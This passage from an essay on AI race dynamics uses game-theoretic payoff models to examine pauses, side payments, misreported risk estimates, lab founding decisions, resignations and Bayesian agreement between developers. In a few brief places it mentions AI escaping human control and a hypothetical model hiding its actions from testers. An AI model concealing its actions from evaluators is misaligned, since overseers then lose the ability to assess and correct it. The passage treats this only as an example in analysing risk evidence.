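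| Own choice | Rival's choice | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 50 | 50 |
| Race | Pause | 90 | 40 |
| Pause | Race | 18 | 8 |
| Race | Race | 51 | 18 |

A does better by racing, whether or not B races. B does better to pause if A pauses, because 50 is more than 40, but to race if A races, because 18 is more than 8. Since A always races, they both race, even though B thinks this has a 70 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. B would pause while A raced only if it thought that joining the race would raise the risk from 60 percent to above about 87 percent.

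Two developers with B's beliefs could sustain a pause, because they would be in an assurance game. Two developers with A's beliefs would both race and would prefer that to a mutual pause, since each expects 51 from a mutual race and 50 from a mutual pause. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this kind of game a Deadlock. It notes that a race can be a Deadlock for only one side, but in its example that side is more likely to win, not less worried about the risk.

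*Why I Think Pause Is Impossible*, another online essay, argues that racing is better than pausing whatever the rival does, even for someone who takes the risk of extinction very seriously. In this game that is true for A but not for B.

### Two thresholds for the same developer

A would keep a voluntary pause only if racing alone were worth no more than 50. If $q$ is its estimate of the risk with one racer, that means

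$$100\,(1-q) \le 50$$

so A's estimate would have to be at least 50 percent. This is A's action threshold, and B's too, because they have the same payoffs. A could become four times as worried, moving from 10 to 40 percent, and it would still break the pause.

A would accept a binding pause, one that neither developer can leave, at a much lower estimate of the risk than it would need to keep a voluntary pause. B will race if A does, so A's alternative to a binding pause is a mutual race. A prefers the pause, which is worth 50, if it puts the risk with two racers above about 17 percent. Its estimate is 15 percent, so it narrowly prefers the race.

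A developer whose estimates lie between these thresholds would support a law that stopped everyone, but without such a law it would break any promise to stop. Suppose it puts the risk at 30 percent with one racer and 35 percent with two. It expects a payoff of 70 from racing alone, 50 from a mutual pause and 39 from a mutual race. It can therefore sincerely call for regulation while it races. Fudenberg and Koh report in *Racing to Ruin* that Amodei said at Davos he would prefer a mutual pause, but added that a deal binding both sides would be very hard to enforce.

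### Paying the optimist

B expects 50 from a mutual pause and 18 from a mutual race, so it would give A up to 32 in exchange for a binding pause. A expects 50 from the pause and 51 from the race, so it needs only 1 to accept. If B gave A 16, for example, A would end up with 66 and B with 34, and each would be better off by its own estimate.

If A is free to break the pause, it can expect 90 from racing alone, compared with 50 from pausing. It therefore needs a payment of 40 to stay, but B won't pay more than 32. In this game, disagreement about the risk rules out a voluntary deal, though an enforceable one is still possible. A payment of 32 would at least lower A's action threshold from 50 percent to 18 percent.

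Even this assumes that a third party holds the money and hands it over only if A pauses to the end. If B paid at the start, A could take the money and race. If B promised to pay at the end, A would worry that B might race instead, since B would gain by racing whenever it owed more than 10.

The gap between 32 and 40 also depends on B being unable to respond. If B could see A racing and join in, A wouldn't get the full 90. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that A's expected payoff falls linearly from 90 if B never responds to 51 if B responds immediately. If B responded halfway through the period, A would expect about 70 from breaking the pause, and a payment of about 21 would be enough to prevent it. B could afford to keep A in a voluntary pause if it could respond within about the first four fifths of the period.

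The voluntary deal can also work if B is more pessimistic. If B put the risk with two racers above 83 percent, it would expect less than 10 from a mutual race and would pay the 40 that A requires. The pause would then hold even though A and B disagreed more. If several developers shared B's fears, they could split the payment, although each would prefer the others to pay.

Real developers would struggle to make such payments in cash. Paying a competitor to stay out of a market is a classic antitrust violation, and four developers already face a lawsuit over an alleged joint slowdown. Payment in kind may be more practical, at least between states. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyze a pact in which the laggard in a technology race gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, which matters when no court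 can hold the parties to it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals falls in a middle range. It also suits cases where the laggard needs persuading. If the optimist is in the lead, a worried laggard has fewer discoveries to offer.

### Guessing what a rival believes

So far, B has known what A believes. Suppose instead that B meets a rival whose beliefs it doesn't know, and let $p$ be B's estimate of the chance that this rival will pause. B expects $50p + 8(1-p)$ from pausing and $40p + 18(1-p)$ from racing. Pausing is at least as good as racing when $p$ is 50 percent or more.

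Two pessimists can fail this test. Suppose B thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its rival shares its fears. A worried rival will pause only if it trusts B, and B puts the chance of that at 60 percent. The chance that the rival pauses is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent, which is too low to pass the test, so B races. If the rival reasons the same way, it races too, although both would have kept to a mutual pause.

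In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study this kind of doubt in a race that firms can't rejoin once they leave. Each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. The firms in the model agree about the risk, but a rational firm could behave like the crazy type if it thought the risk was low enough. In the paper's example, racing exposes everyone to a hazard of 1, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in each unit of time. A firm that put the hazard below 0.5 would, like A, never want to stop, even if its rival already had.

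What happens in that example depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is willing to stop. If firms take two units of time on average to notice that a rival has stopped, the paper's formulas give these results:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms always race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop at once or never |
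| Above about 17% | Willing firms probably stop |

In the last row, if each firm thinks there is an even chance that its rival is willing to stop, the probability that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4 percent.

These firms need far less trust than B does. Each gains about ten times as much by trusting a rival that is willing to pause as it loses by trusting one that isn't, because disaster is certain if nobody stops. B gains 10 if the rival it trusts pauses and loses 10 if that rival races. So how much trust a pause requires depends heavily on how bad the race would be without it.

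Better monitoring doesn't always make up for a lack of trust. Suppose each firm in the example thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of whether the rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, the firms can still stop together, because waiting for confirmation would be too dangerous. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each firm would rather see the other stop first, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news arrives within about 0.6 units.

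Learning what a rival believes can also make a pause either more or less likely. If B thinks its rival will probably pause, B pauses. If B then learns that the rival is A, it starts racing, which B estimates raises the risk from 60 to 70 percent. But if two pessimists are racing because each suspects the other will race, learning each other's estimates could help them stop.

Information about capability has similarly mixed effects on the risk of disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) compares races in which states know nothing about capabilities, know only their own, or know everyone's. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close have reason to compete harder. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. The private information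 in this model is about who is ahead, not about how dangerous the technology is.

Developers can also misread each other's actions. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. A developer that buys more chips during a pause may only want to keep up if the pause fails. Its rival may see the purchase as preparation for a race and break the pause first.

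### Reasons to misstate an estimate

A and B could try to resolve this uncertainty by stating their risk estimates, but both have reasons to lie. Suppose they are negotiating a payment from B to A for a binding pause. A would accept as little as 1, but by claiming to see no risk, it could say that a mutual race was worth 60 to it and demand at least 10. B would pay up to 32, but by claiming that the risk with two racers was only 20 percent, it could say that the race was worth 48 to it and refuse to pay more than 2. If both stick to these claims, the deal fails, even though both would have accepted any payment between 1 and 32.

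When no money is involved, A has the opposite incentive, to seem worried. If A convinces B that A will pause, B pauses and A can race alone, which raises A's expected payoff from 51 to 90. A genuine pessimist also wants its rival to trust it, because a mutual pause would raise its payoff from 18 to 50. Both therefore have a reason to say they would pause if their rival did, so saying it reveals little.

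In this game, a genuine pessimist can't prove its sincerity by making a sacrifice, such as giving up some revenue. A gains 39 from winning B's trust and the pessimist gains only 32, so A would make any sacrifice that the pessimist would. A gesture would be more convincing if it did little harm to a developer that really pauses and a lot to one that secretly races. Allowing outside inspectors into a developer's data centers is one example.

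### Who decides when a pause is over

Developers that agree to start a pause may disagree about when to end it. Suppose two developers with the same payoffs as A and B put the risk from one racer at 55 and 60 percent. Both estimates are above the 50 percent threshold, so the developers can sustain a pause. Suppose also that safety research during the pause lowers each estimate by a tenth of its current value every year. The less worried developer reaches 50 percent after about 11 months and resumes. The other would have waited about 10 more months, but it resumes too because its rival is now racing.

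Neither developer thinks AI is safe at that point. The first to resume still sees an even chance of catastrophe, but now finds racing alone as attractive as pausing. If it knew that its rival would follow at once, it would instead compare pausing with a race between the two, and would resume only when it put the risk from that race below 17 percent. If that estimate started at 65 percent and fell at the same rate, the pause would last about 13 years instead of 11 months. Real safety research won't progress so smoothly, but the example shows that the length of a pause can depend heavily on how quickly rivals can respond.

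With more developers, the unilateralist's curse applies to the end date. If five developers' preferred dates scatter independently around two years, with a standard deviation of six months, the earliest will fall at about 17 months on average. To avoid this, the developers would have to agree on an end date in advance or let somebody else decide. A commenter on *Why I Think Pause Is Impossible* points out that safely coordinating the end of a pause is a problem in itself, even in a world that has solved most of the others.

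An impatient laggard may be less of a threat. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks, finds that if the laggard isn't very capable, or the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard won't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### When disagreement does no harm

A's and B's estimates differ by 50 percentage points, but that gap breaks the pause only because the action threshold lies between them. If $a$ is the payoff from racing alone without a catastrophe, $b$ the payoff from a mutual pause and $k$ the payoff from a catastrophe, the threshold is

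$$q^* = \frac{a-b}{a-k}$$

Changing one payoff at a time can move the threshold below both estimates or above both:

| Change to the game | Action threshold | A, at 10% | B, at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Breaks the pause | Keeps it |
| A mutual pause is worth 95 instead of 50 | 5% | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| A catastrophe counts as −500 instead of 0 | 8% | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Racing alone pays 300 instead of 100 | 83% | Breaks it | Breaks it |

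A pause might be worth 95 if developers could keep earning money from their existing models. A and B would still disagree about the risk, but neither would gain by racing alone. If racing alone paid 300, B would break the pause too, so persuading A to adopt B's estimate would not save it. With the original payoffs, two developers who put the risk at 48 and 52 percent could not sustain a voluntary pause, even though they almost agree.

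In the third row, where a catastrophe counts as −500, B prefers to pause even if A races, because the risk added by a second racer would outweigh anything B could gain. A knows this and also pauses, since it expects only 40 from racing alone, less than from a mutual pause. A mutual pause is therefore the only equilibrium. Two developers with A's beliefs could also sustain a pause in this game, but they could get stuck in a race instead. The disagreement helps here because B is worried enough to pause whether or not it trusts A to do the same.

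Agreement about the risk can also make things worse. In the original game, suppose A and B both adopted the average of their estimates, which is 35 percent with one racer and 42.5 percent with two. Each would then expect 65 from racing alone, so B would no longer keep a voluntary pause either. But each would expect only 34.5 if both raced, so both would accept a binding pause without payment.

### Adding disagreement to existing models

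Several models of AI races leave out disagreement about the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and perceive the benefits and risks the same way. They conclude that cooperation requires both a shared assessment of the risk and ways to verify that each side keeps its commitments. Roussel and colleagues expect that different beliefs about how harmful losing control would be would affect whether a moratorium is rational, but they leave the question to future work.

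In the numerical example of Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries accelerate if the shared cost of acceleration is 1, and mutual caution is stable if the cost is 3. If one country believes the cost is 1 and the other believes it is 3, both accelerate, just as A and B do. But the optimistic country expects 5 from mutual acceleration and 6 from mutual caution, so it would accept a binding agreement without payment. It expects 7 from accelerating alone, so a payment of 1 would make it indifferent between keeping and breaking a voluntary agreement. The pessimistic country would pay up to 3, so it can afford a voluntary deal here, because the optimist has much less to gain by cheating than A does.

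In Roussel and colleagues' model, whether both states pause can depend on which one is more optimistic about the harm from losing control. Suppose the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning at equal effort and the winner takes everything. The optimist thinks losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win is good, and the other state thinks it would be five times as bad. If the frontrunner is the optimist, both states pause, because the frontrunner's lead makes racing unattractive even to an optimist and the laggard is worried enough to follow. If the laggard is the optimist, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

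*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives disagreement the smallest role, because a player in its model assumes that its rival will deploy anyway. The damage from a catastrophe then doesn't affect the player's choice, but the chance that the AGI is safe still does. If deployment costs 10 and the winner takes everything, a player that thinks the AGI is 90 percent likely to be safe deploys when it is worth more than about 11, while a player that thinks it is 40 percent likely to be safe deploys when it is worth more than 25. If the AGI is worth 50, both players deploy despite their disagreement about the risk.

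## Why developers who fear catastrophe keep building

In the game between A and B, the pessimist races only because racing is its best reply to a rival that will race anyway. Developers who publicly fear a catastrophe usually give a more hopeful reason for continuing to build. They believe the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier than without that company.

### The case for staying

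Amodei calls this strategy the "Race to the Top". He argues that the risk of disaster depends on what developers do, rather than being fixed, so a company that makes careful choices and gets its rivals to copy them could bring the total risk below what it would be without the company. Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes. They may also copy its practices to compete for the staff and customers those practices attract. Detailed public analyses of the risks should help outsiders oversee the industry.

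Amodei says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI, but some of his staff seem to see it that way. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, described his Anthropic colleagues as "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected no rival to be as responsible.

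A frontier developer can also do safety research on the strongest models, including ones it hasn't released. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the alignment of that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

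Staying at the frontier may also give a company more say over the law. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, observes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safeguard would slow the industry. This makes it much easier for them to require something that developers already do.

Finally, Amodei fears that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly said in September that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. This is a better argument against an American pause than for any one company staying at the frontier, because OpenAI and Google would probably still be ahead of the Chinese developers if Anthropic left.

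The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is much more pessimistic. He joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design its models' character, even though he thought the technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic itself might be responsible. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) writes that better medicine and economic growth can't justify building superintelligence with current safety knowledge, and that the only viable justification is that someone else may build it anyway. If all developers could be sure of a joint pause, Carlsmith would no longer have a reason to build, but Amodei still would have some reason because he also wants the benefits.

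Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This commits Anthropic to very little. Developer B, who puts the risk at 60 percent if one developer races, still thinks a safe outcome is possible, and so would not have to stop under the same condition. Carlsmith suggests that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

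### The same argument in 2015

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and Musk worried that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* calls DeepMind's success probably one of the major reasons for founding OpenAI. DeepMind's founders had less reason to make this argument when they started in 2010, because they had few rivals to hold back.

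OpenAI's founders planned unusual protections. Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including Musk and Bill Gates, oversee it. In an email that OpenAI later published, he described a plan to require the board's consent before releasing anything that might endanger humanity.

OpenAI intensified the competition for researchers as soon as it launched in December 2015. That day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to all of OpenAI's staff, and the next day the founders raised everyone's salary by $100,000. Two months later, Musk told a co-founder to offer new recruits even more, because otherwise OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind". By then, an outsider had warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its research openly might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, replied that it would make sense to become less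 open as they got closer to building AI.

Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Musk later founded xAI. The founders of each new company could argue that AI was coming anyway, but starting another company also made its arrival slightly more likely.

### When a careful developer helps

A careful developer reduces the risk only if its extra care lowers the risk more than the extra competition it causes raises it. Suppose three developers are equally likely to be the first to build superintelligent AI. The careful one's system would carry a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and either rival's would carry 30 percent. The total risk is the average of the three, 25 percent. If the careful developer left, the risk would be 30 percent. Its presence therefore helps only if the extra competition adds less than 5 percentage points to the risk.

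If there are $N$ equally matched developers, the careful one's system carries a risk $c$ and every other system carries a risk $r$, the most extra risk $x$ that competition can add before the careful developer does harm is

$$x = \frac{r-c}{N}$$

With five developers instead of three, the limit is 3 points. A careful developer has less to offer when it has more competitors, because it is less likely to be first.

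The limit also depends on what else its presence changes:

| Change to the example | Risk with the careful developer, before extra competition | Risk without it | Extra competition it can cause before doing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 30% | 5 points |
| It has only a 1 in 5 chance of being first | 27% | 30% | 3 points |
| Its own system carries a 24% risk | 28% | 30% | 2 points |
| Rivals copy its practices and reduce their risk to 27% | 23% | 30% | 7 points |
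| If it closed, its staff would join the rivals and reduce their risk to 27% | 25% | 27% | 2 points |

The last row reflects a caveat from Carlsmith. He feels worse about a world without Anthropic, but notes that imagining that world also means asking what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

A developer's influence on its rivals can matter more than its chance of being first. If rivals reduced their risk to 27 percent by copying it, a developer with a 1 in 5 chance of being first could add up to 5.4 points of risk through extra competition without raising the total risk. The original limit was 5 points, for a developer that was as likely as its rivals to be first but had no influence on them. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and says a company can still influence others from behind, but less powerfully. A developer that wants to reduce the total risk might therefore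 do best to stay close to the leaders without trying to overtake them.

Competition can also do harm by leaving less time for safety research. Suppose every extra year of research would lower each developer's risk by a tenth of its current value. Without the careful developer, the other two would need about 21 extra months to reduce their risk from 30 to 25 percent. If the careful developer's presence made superintelligence arrive more than 21 months sooner, the world would be safer without that developer.

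A developer could pass this test and still take part in something with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks that joining Anthropic is probably right for him, but that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

### Founders who overrate their own care

The unilateralist's curse also applies to the decision to enter the race. Anyone with enough money and talent can found an AI company, and the people most likely to do so for safety's sake are those who most overestimate how careful they would be.

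Suppose that two developers are already racing, each with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, and that a third would add 3 points through extra competition. The newcomer would lower the overall risk only if its own system carried a risk below 21 percent. Five groups consider entering, all of them as risky as the existing developers. If their estimates of their own risk vary independently around 30 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, each group has an 18 percent chance of estimating its risk at below 21 percent, and there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will.

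Groups that decide to enter would estimate their own risk at about 15 percent on average. They would sincerely describe themselves as the careful developer in the example, but any one of them that joined the two existing developers would raise the total risk from 30 to 33 percent.

Some founders really are more careful than others. If the groups' true risks average 30 percent and vary as widely as the errors in their estimates, a group that puts its own risk at 15 percent should expect its true risk to be about halfway between 15 and 30 percent, at 22.5 percent. Its entry would still be slightly harmful. The company would be worth founding only if the group estimated its own risk at below 12 percent.

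No founder could measure these quantities, but OpenAI may be a real example of the problem. Its founders wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement", but Coxon, who worked there before moving to Anthropic, says its staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If he is right, the founders overestimated how careful their company would be once it had grown and had rivals. Carlsmith has heard a similar worry that Anthropic is overconfident about how far it would put safety ahead of ordinary commercial incentives.

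### Resignations and the charge of self-interest

Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation on September 8, 2026, after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such powerful systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon did not call the safety work fake.

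In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he expected it to cut corners under the pressure to race, and thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help people justify pushing ahead. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he may not have seen how it makes its hardest decisions. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which makes his attack on both companies somewhat more credible.

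According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The Race to the Top explains only the fear of competitors.

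Other researchers had already left AI companies over safety, although most of the public criticism was of OpenAI. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned over conflicts of values and warned of a world in peril, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that he left to write poetry and other work. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause later that month, so his departure evidently did not make its commitments stricter.

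Critics suspect that developers believe the case for staying in the race because it suits them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political commentator Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says his commercial ambitions come first. Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale, and that his proposals for slowing the industry all benefit Anthropic. A sincere developer would also propose rules that it thought sensible and already followed, so this doesn't prove bad faith. Outsiders can therefore learn little about a developer's motives from its decision to stay in the race.

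Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. But Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to judge that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, because its old policy would otherwise have required it to pause or slow down alone. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments. Anthropic relieved the pressure by dropping the requirement, which made honest assessments easier but left less to stop the company if an assessment was bad.

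Individual employees face the same problem. One reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable accepting shares in a company whose models he might have to judge unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that owning shares barely affected his own decisions, and that living among other AI researchers probably distorted people's views far more. Another reader answered that people often don't notice what influences them. Carlsmith acknowledges the risk and plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave.

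### What leaving would change

If a worried developer leaves, the most optimistic one remains. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, removing a pessimist has no effect, because the pessimist would have held back anyway. The result changes if pessimists race in response to their rivals. If B left its race with A, it would expect the risk to fall from 70 to 60 percent, because neither developer in that game is more careful than the other. A developer in B's position that cared only about preventing a catastrophe would leave. Staying is justified on safety grounds only if the developer is safer than its rivals or makes them safer.

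The effect of one person leaving depends on their job. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, and losing a pretraining researcher may slow a company slightly. Hubinger works on alignment, and losing an alignment researcher may make a company's models more dangerous. Stanciuc presents Coxon's exit and Hubinger's decision to stay as different responses to the same reasoning. Given their jobs, both could have been right. However, if the most worried staff keep leaving, more optimistic colleagues will make the company's decisions.

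Carlsmith rejects the argument that a careful company should act as it would want every developer to act, and so stop. His reason is that some developers apparently intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does. Karnofsky agrees, and says some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause by one developer as an opportunity. In effect, both believe that at least one real developer resembles A.

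Leaving could still help by drawing attention to the danger, though Karnofsky doubts that it would in most situations. When a developer can't show that the risk is low or convince others that it is high, he expects people to dismiss a pause by one company as a false alarm. Williams and Freund (2026) are more hopeful in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI. They think a pause would have been a believable sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act.

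The reaction to Coxon's post somewhat supports their view. The post had more than 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. But Coxon's warning carried more weight because Hubinger and Marks confirmed parts of it while still working at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist had also called for slower development two days before Coxon resigned, so Coxon's departure was only one of several causes of the debate that followed.

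Forlini objects that Coxon didn't say what people should do about the danger, but Coxon did suggest that his fellow researchers call for different conditions instead of carrying on because "it's happening anyway". Staff who are hard to replace could demand this without resigning first.

A developer could also give up only its most dangerous work. The computer scientist Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, thinks AI companies should stop expanding agents that run unsupervised for days with hacking tools and few limits on their actions. He doubts that these agents could become superintelligent, but thinks they could still do enormous harm. He expects stopping to cost the companies almost no revenue. That may be too optimistic, since OpenAI now sells agents that are always on, although these have more restrictions than the ones Newport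 describes. Some of the incidents that alarmed him also happened during tests of how well models could hack, and developers need such tests to find out how dangerous their models are.

### Whether safety practices have spread

The influence argument depends on rivals copying a careful developer. Anthropic published the first company policy for managing catastrophic AI risks in September 2023. In a February 2026 review of the results, Anthropic (2026) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. Some companies had also built filters similar to Anthropic's to block help with bioweapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such policies, many modeled on Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these policies in their rules.

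This is good evidence that safety practices can spread, but Anthropic may not deserve all the credit. Karnofsky developed the idea and pitched it to companies with METR, an outside evaluator that doesn't build frontier models. METR might have persuaded some companies without Anthropic's example. Karnofsky also believes the policy made Anthropic itself safer, because without it the company would not have made its models so resistant to users who try to get around their safeguards. He is unsure whether that was worth the effort.

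A newer example is Anthropic's decision in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Amodei reports that a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Karpf doubts that these evaluators will constrain companies much. He expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earn far less than the staff they work beside, and he expects the industry to capture them without government enforcement.

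Weaker commitments can spread too. In its original proposal, METR suggested that a careful developer might continue in some situations if its rivals created unacceptable risks. Anthropic's 2024 policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, and OpenAI published a similar exception six months later. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision to abandon its pause pledge as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they welcome Anthropic's new promise to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards when the cost is similar.

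Anthropic concedes that its policy did not create the agreement about risk it had hoped for, partly because tests of dangerous capabilities gave ambiguous results. Rivals have mostly copied measures that a company can adopt without slowing down much. The bioweapon filters address misuse by people but do little to prevent an AI from escaping human control. Marks says researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", so even the most careful developer does not yet have a reliable solution to that problem for others to copy.

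## Whether shared evidence can bring risk estimates together

Worried developers often keep building because they expect somebody less worried to build anyway. If evidence could convince the less worried, that reason would largely disappear. Economists have proved that, under certain conditions, rational people who know each other's opinions must agree, but AI developers don't meet those conditions.

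### When rational people must agree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start from the same beliefs can't knowingly disagree. The theorem assumes a common prior, meaning that the two people's probabilities matched for every possibility before either saw any private evidence. It also assumes that their current estimates are common knowledge, so that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Under these assumptions their estimates must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence and never describe it to each other.

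To see why, let $M$ be the set of situations that remain possible given everything the two people commonly know. The first person's private evidence divides $M$ into smaller sets. In each of these the first person would give the same estimate, $q_1$, because otherwise the estimate wouldn't be common knowledge. If the chance of catastrophe is $q_1$ in every part of $M$, it is also $q_1$ in $M$ as a whole. The same reasoning applies to the second person's estimate, $q_2$. Since they share a prior, they must agree on the chance of catastrophe within $M$:

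$$q_1 = P(\text{catastrophe} \mid M) = q_2$$

The theorem doesn't explain how estimates become common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that people with a common prior can make their estimates common knowledge by taking turns announcing and revising them. This works whenever each person's evidence could have taken only finitely many forms.

Suppose there are nine equally likely situations, numbered 1 to 9, and only 3 and 4 lead to catastrophe. One firm's evidence shows whether the real situation is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. A second firm's evidence shows whether it is in the group 1–4, in the group 5–8, or is situation 9. The real situation is 1.

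| Turn | Who speaks | Estimate | What the other firm can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First firm | 33% | It is not 7, 8 or 9 |
| 2 | Second firm | 50% | It is 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| 3 | First firm | 33% | It is not 4 |
| 4 | Second firm | 33% | Nothing new |

At turn 3 the first firm repeats its estimate, which tells the second firm that the real situation is not 4, because in that case the first firm would by then have been certain of catastrophe. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct examples in which both sides repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of turns before one side suddenly changes its estimate.

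Firms that reach agreement this way can still leave information unused. Suppose two independent tests each come out red or green with equal probability, and a catastrophe follows if and only if the results differ. Each of two firms has seen the result of a different test. Both put the risk at 50 percent and have no reason to change their estimates, although they would know the answer for certain if they compared results. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare in theory, because others can nearly always infer the evidence behind an exact estimate. They can infer much less from a range such as "10 to 25 percent."

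Outsiders also can't learn much about whether two people are rational by watching their opinions change. *Rational dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that any finite exchange that ends in agreement could have come from two rational people, however much their opinions swing along the way.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse would disappear if all developers made the same estimate of an act's value. But they doubt that people have identical priors, and they note that it is hard to make honest estimates common knowledge. Developers A and B had reasons to overstate their estimates and reasons to understate them.

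### What two shared results do to A and B

A and B don't have a common prior. A starts at 10 percent and B at 60, where both figures are the risk if one developer races. Suppose they now see the same test result, and that this result is five times as probable if catastrophe is coming as it is if not. Its likelihood ratio is 5. Each developer should multiply its odds by that number:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

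A's odds of catastrophe rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of 36 percent. B's rise from 3:2 to 15:2, or 88 percent.

| Shared evidence | A | B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 60.0% | 50.0 |
| One alarming result | 35.7% | 88.2% | 52.5 |
| Two alarming results | 73.5% | 97.4% | 23.9 |
| Two alarming results, but A gives each a ratio of only 1.2 | 13.8% | 97.4% | 83.6 |
| One reassuring result (ratio 1/5) | 2.2% | 23.1% | 20.9 |

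The first alarming result leaves them slightly further apart, though both have updated correctly and in the same direction. B's odds are 13.5 times A's at the start and stay 13.5 times A's however much evidence they share. The gap in percentage points closes only when the evidence has pushed both of them towards the same end of the scale. (The second result also has to be new. Running the same test again on the same model would tell them very little.)

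However, a pause requires only that A's estimate cross its action threshold, even if the gap remains. The threshold for a voluntary pause is 50 percent, so the first result isn't enough but the second is. For a binding pause with two racers, the threshold is about 17 percent. A starts at 15 percent, so a likelihood ratio of 1.14 would be enough. Even if A assigns the first result a ratio of only 1.2, its estimate rises to 17.5 percent and it prefers the binding pause. So a developer can come to support a joint rule while still thinking its rivals are badly wrong about the danger.

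### When developers read the same result differently

A isn't necessarily being stubborn in the table's fourth row, because A and B can accept the same test result and still disagree about what it means. Suppose a model hid its actions from its testers. B thinks half of all dangerous models would do this and only a tenth of safe ones, which gives a ratio of 5. A thinks the testers set up such contrived situations that 40 percent of safe models would do it too, compared with 48 percent of dangerous ones, which gives a ratio of 1.2.

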